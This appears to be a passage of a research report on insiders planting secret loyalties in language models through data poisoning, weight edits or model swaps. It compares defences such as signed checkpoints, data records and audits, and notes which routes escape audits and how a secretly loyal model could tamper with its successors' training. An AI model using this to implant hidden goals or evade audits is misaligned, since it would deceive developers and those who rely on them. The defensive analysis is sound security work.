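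A swap is attractive under Plan C because the substitute is never audited, whereas a poisoned model comes out of the company's own training run and is audited. Better audits therefore make poisoning harder without affecting a swap, so a company that improves its audits but leaves its deployed weights unprotected may only lead an insider to swap the weights instead. Davidson thought in January 2026 that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time even by conversation alone. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this was optimistic for narrow loyalties, because detection rates stayed low overall even when the auditors knew whom the model favoured.

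Davidson suspected that frontier companies were still at Plan C. Some have since described measures that would move them towards Plan B, such as Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights a deployed model is using. Those descriptions don't show that any company has reached Plan B against its own senior staff.

He also suggests putting about 55% of new research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. He thinks the baseline risk is highest under Plan C, but that machine learning research can do little about it beyond demonstrating the danger, because preventing swaps is a matter of ordinary information security. He expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run and regards it as a stopgap while companies build the records that Plan A needs. He thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because capable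 AI could speed up the engineering.

Plan B should stop an edit to a deployed model, since the edit counts as a swap. But neither Plan B's check on deployed weights nor Plan A's data record would reveal an edit made to a checkpoint before the audit. Detecting that edit requires signed checkpoints throughout training, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

### Four conditions compared

A slightly stricter definition of tracking makes the comparison clearer. A developer tracks its data if it records every training example and its source, and the training program rejects any example not in the record. It tracks its weights if the training program signs each checkpoint when saving it, and every later program checks the signature before loading the checkpoint. In both cases, the insider must be unable to alter the record or use the signing key.

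| What the developer tracks | Data poisoning | Weight editing | Model swap | Most useful protection to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Open | Open | Open | Signed checkpoints, checked at every load |
| Only data | Open, but the examples stay on record | Open | Open | Signed checkpoints, checked at every load |
| Only weights | Open | Breaks the signature | Breaks the signature | A complete data record, with a second person approving changes |
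| Both | Open only to examples that pass review | Breaks the signature | Breaks the signature | Independent control of keys, records and training code |

If a developer tracks neither its training data nor its weights, the insider's choice depends largely on what they can access. A data vendor's employee can only poison the data. An insider who can write to the weights has more control over the result if they swap in a substitute model than if they poison the data, because the substitute is trained outside the developer's process. Editing the weights needs less computing power than a swap, but published edits to language models mostly plant fixed responses. Davidson's ranking is therefore convincing for an insider who wants to plant an objective. For a simple backdoor, a swap has less of an advantage over an edit. Signatures are the best first protection here because one check covers both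 swaps and edits.

Tracking only the data gives less protection than it may appear to. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned samples, and they call it a primary line of defence. Their result is a good reason to keep a data record, although filters have missed other poisoned datasets. But customers may not be using the model the record describes, and a developer who found nothing wrong in the dataset could wrongly conclude that the deployed model was safe.

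Tracking only the weights has the opposite effect. Swapping or editing them carries a high risk of discovery, so poisoning is the main route left, as in Banerjee and Aarne's ranking. Poisoned training produces a properly signed checkpoint because the developer's own program writes it.

The defence then depends mostly on the audit. Davidson suggests several ways to strengthen it. The developer could keep some details of its methods from staff who don't need them, give the auditors plenty of computing power, and let them make the last changes to the model before release. It could also monitor the deployed model closely enough to block harmful actions even if the audit missed their cause.

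When a developer tracks both weights and training data, an insider has to go through the company's official procedures, though poisoned examples might still pass review. Davidson also suggests that companies check the origin of any data generated partway through a training run before using it. Training code is another weak point because it can alter data or weights while it runs. ByteDance's allegation concerned code, which neither a data record nor a signed checkpoint would cover. The Grok incident is a warning that any review procedure gives little protection if an employee can bypass it.

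Even an attack that succeeded under this condition would leave evidence of which account made the change. That should deter some people, but the legal threat is uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne note that US economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably have to charge other insiders under the main US computer crime law, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether it covers employees who subvert a model through their legitimate access.

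### If goal-editing became reliable

Nobody has yet edited an open-ended aim into a general-purpose language model, so the effects of a reliable method can only be inferred. Suppose someone with write access could describe an aim in plain language and, within an hour, get back a checkpoint that pursued it across many situations and otherwise behaved as before.

Precise goal-editing would first affect an insider's choice between editing a model and swapping it for another. A swap's main advantage today is that training can shape broader behaviour than an edit can. Precise goal-editing would remove that advantage, along with the need for a private training run, which defenders can look for in computing logs. It would also be faster, giving security staff less time to notice unusual activity before a release. The time between the end of training and the signing of the final checkpoint would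 matter more than it does now, which is a reason for the training program to sign the file automatically as soon as training ends.

An editor could also make several attempts and keep the best. If one attempt in five produces the intended aim, a single poisoned run succeeds 20% of the time. Ten independent edits include at least one success with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The editor would still have to check that the edit worked, which means testing the model in many unfamiliar situations on processors that the company can monitor. Reliable goal-editing would reduce this testing but not eliminate it, because a careful insider would want some confirmation before taking the risk.

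A plan that needs fewer people is also less likely to leak. If each participant independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, a plan with five people has about a 59% chance of staying secret (0.9⁵), and a plan with two people has an 81% chance. The difference would matter most for executives, who might need no human help if an AI agent could carry out the edit.

A direct weight edit leaves no poisoned dataset to search, so investigators would have to rely on access logs, comparisons between checkpoints and tests of the model itself.

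The largest effect might come from legitimate use of goal-editing. At present, nobody should be changing a model's weights after training ends, so any change is suspicious. If goal-editing worked well, developers would want to use it themselves, for example to correct a model that flatters users or gives up too early on long tasks. Changes to finished weights would become routine, more employees would have permission to make them, and a hidden edit would be one approved change among many. A signature would confirm that somebody had approved the file, but not that the edit did only what they had been told it would do.

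Developers could respond by reviewing edits as they review code. Zeng and colleagues argue that weights should be treated like code, with an audit before deployment and monitoring of later updates. For each edit, a developer could require a written record of the purpose, the exact procedure and the starting checkpoint. A second person could then repeat the edit and compare the results. This would be much easier than checking a training run, since repeating an edit might take an hour instead of months. This check would catch an edit that departed from its recorded procedure, but identifying a malicious procedure would require expert review.

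Several obstacles would remain however good the editing became. The editor would need write access to the weights, so better editing would not directly help a vendor's employee or the author of a web page. An unapproved edit would still break the signature, and a successor trained from scratch would not inherit the edit. Reliable goal-editing would make it easier to repeat the edit on each new model, but each repetition would risk discovery. At a 5% risk each time, the chance of discovery over ten models would be about 40%.

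A breakthrough in goal-editing would therefore change an insider's choice mainly at developers that don't track their weights. There, editing would probably replace swapping as the easiest way to implant a hidden objective. At developers that do track their weights, poisoning would remain the main opening, and goal-editing would change little unless routine edits had weakened the signature check. The developers most exposed to such a breakthrough are already exposed to a swap, and tracking their weights would help protect them against both.

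### Could defenders use the same tools?

A tool that can write a goal into a model might also help an auditor identify one. Reliable editing would probably require a way to tell which weights support a goal and to check that an edit had worked, and an auditor could use both. In a small precedent, AI agents helped Zeng and colleagues develop the Lazarus edits, and agents also built the detector that caught most of them.

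Secret loyalties may be better suited to this approach than other hidden objectives. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secret loyalty gives defenders a starting point because it serves a specific principal, unlike misalignment that emerges by accident. An auditor could list the people, companies and governments that could plausibly benefit and test the model for loyalty to each. Lamerton and Roger found that, with current methods, knowing the principal helped less than one might hope. A tool that measured how much weight a model gives to a named person's interests would make such a list far more useful.

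But a tool that can give a model a chosen goal may not be able to identify the goals already present in an unfamiliar model. The language model that planted backdoors at Tsinghua worked by trial and error, guided by a score, and a goal-editing tool might work the same way. Testing is also easier for the attacker, who knows which goal to look for, than for the auditor, who has to consider many.

Defenders might sometimes be able to remove a hidden goal without reading it. Davidson asks whether a developer that acts last could remove a triggered loyalty without knowing the trigger. One of his suggestions is to train ten other triggers into the model, train them out again, and hope that the unknown one disappears with them. If goal-editing were reliable, the developer could try a more direct method and write the approved goals into every model just before signing it. Nobody knows whether this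 would displace a hidden objective or leave it in place beside the approved ones. The Qwen model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied could follow its task through several sets of attention heads, so overwriting one copy of a goal might not be enough. This redundancy would also hinder the insider, and a method that overcame it for one side would probably work for the other.

### What the ranking depends on

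The four conditions describe how well a developer is protected against a particular person, so several can apply to one company at once. An engineer may be constrained by signed checkpoints and a complete data record, while an executive who can order somebody to sign a different file is constrained by neither. A swap may remain the easiest route for that executive even if the company has applied all of Plan A to the rest of its staff. The ranking depends more on which protections apply to the insider than on any measurement of how well editing or poisoning works.

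The choice also depends on how much the insider fears punishment. A long-serving employee might accept poisoning's lower chance of success because poisoning is easier to pass off as carelessness, but someone recruited by a foreign government who expected to leave the country might not.

The choice also depends on how long the implant has to last. Poisoned documents can stay in a corpus and affect later models, which favours poisoning for an insider with a distant aim. That advantage could disappear as AI does more of the work of building AI. Davidson expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic once models match human experts at AI research, because a secretly loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors. An insider would need only one successful implant, and so would have more reason to choose the route most certain to work once. The fact that retraining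 removes a weight edit would then offer much less protection than it does today.

The least certain assumption is that poisoning and swapping can already give an insider what they want. Experiments have not yet produced a model that finds its own ways to serve one person across all its work. If ordinary training is enough to do this in more capable models, reliable goal-editing would mostly let insiders do faster what they could already do. If it isn't, goal-editing would be the first way to create an open-ended secret loyalty, and more insiders would have something worth attempting.
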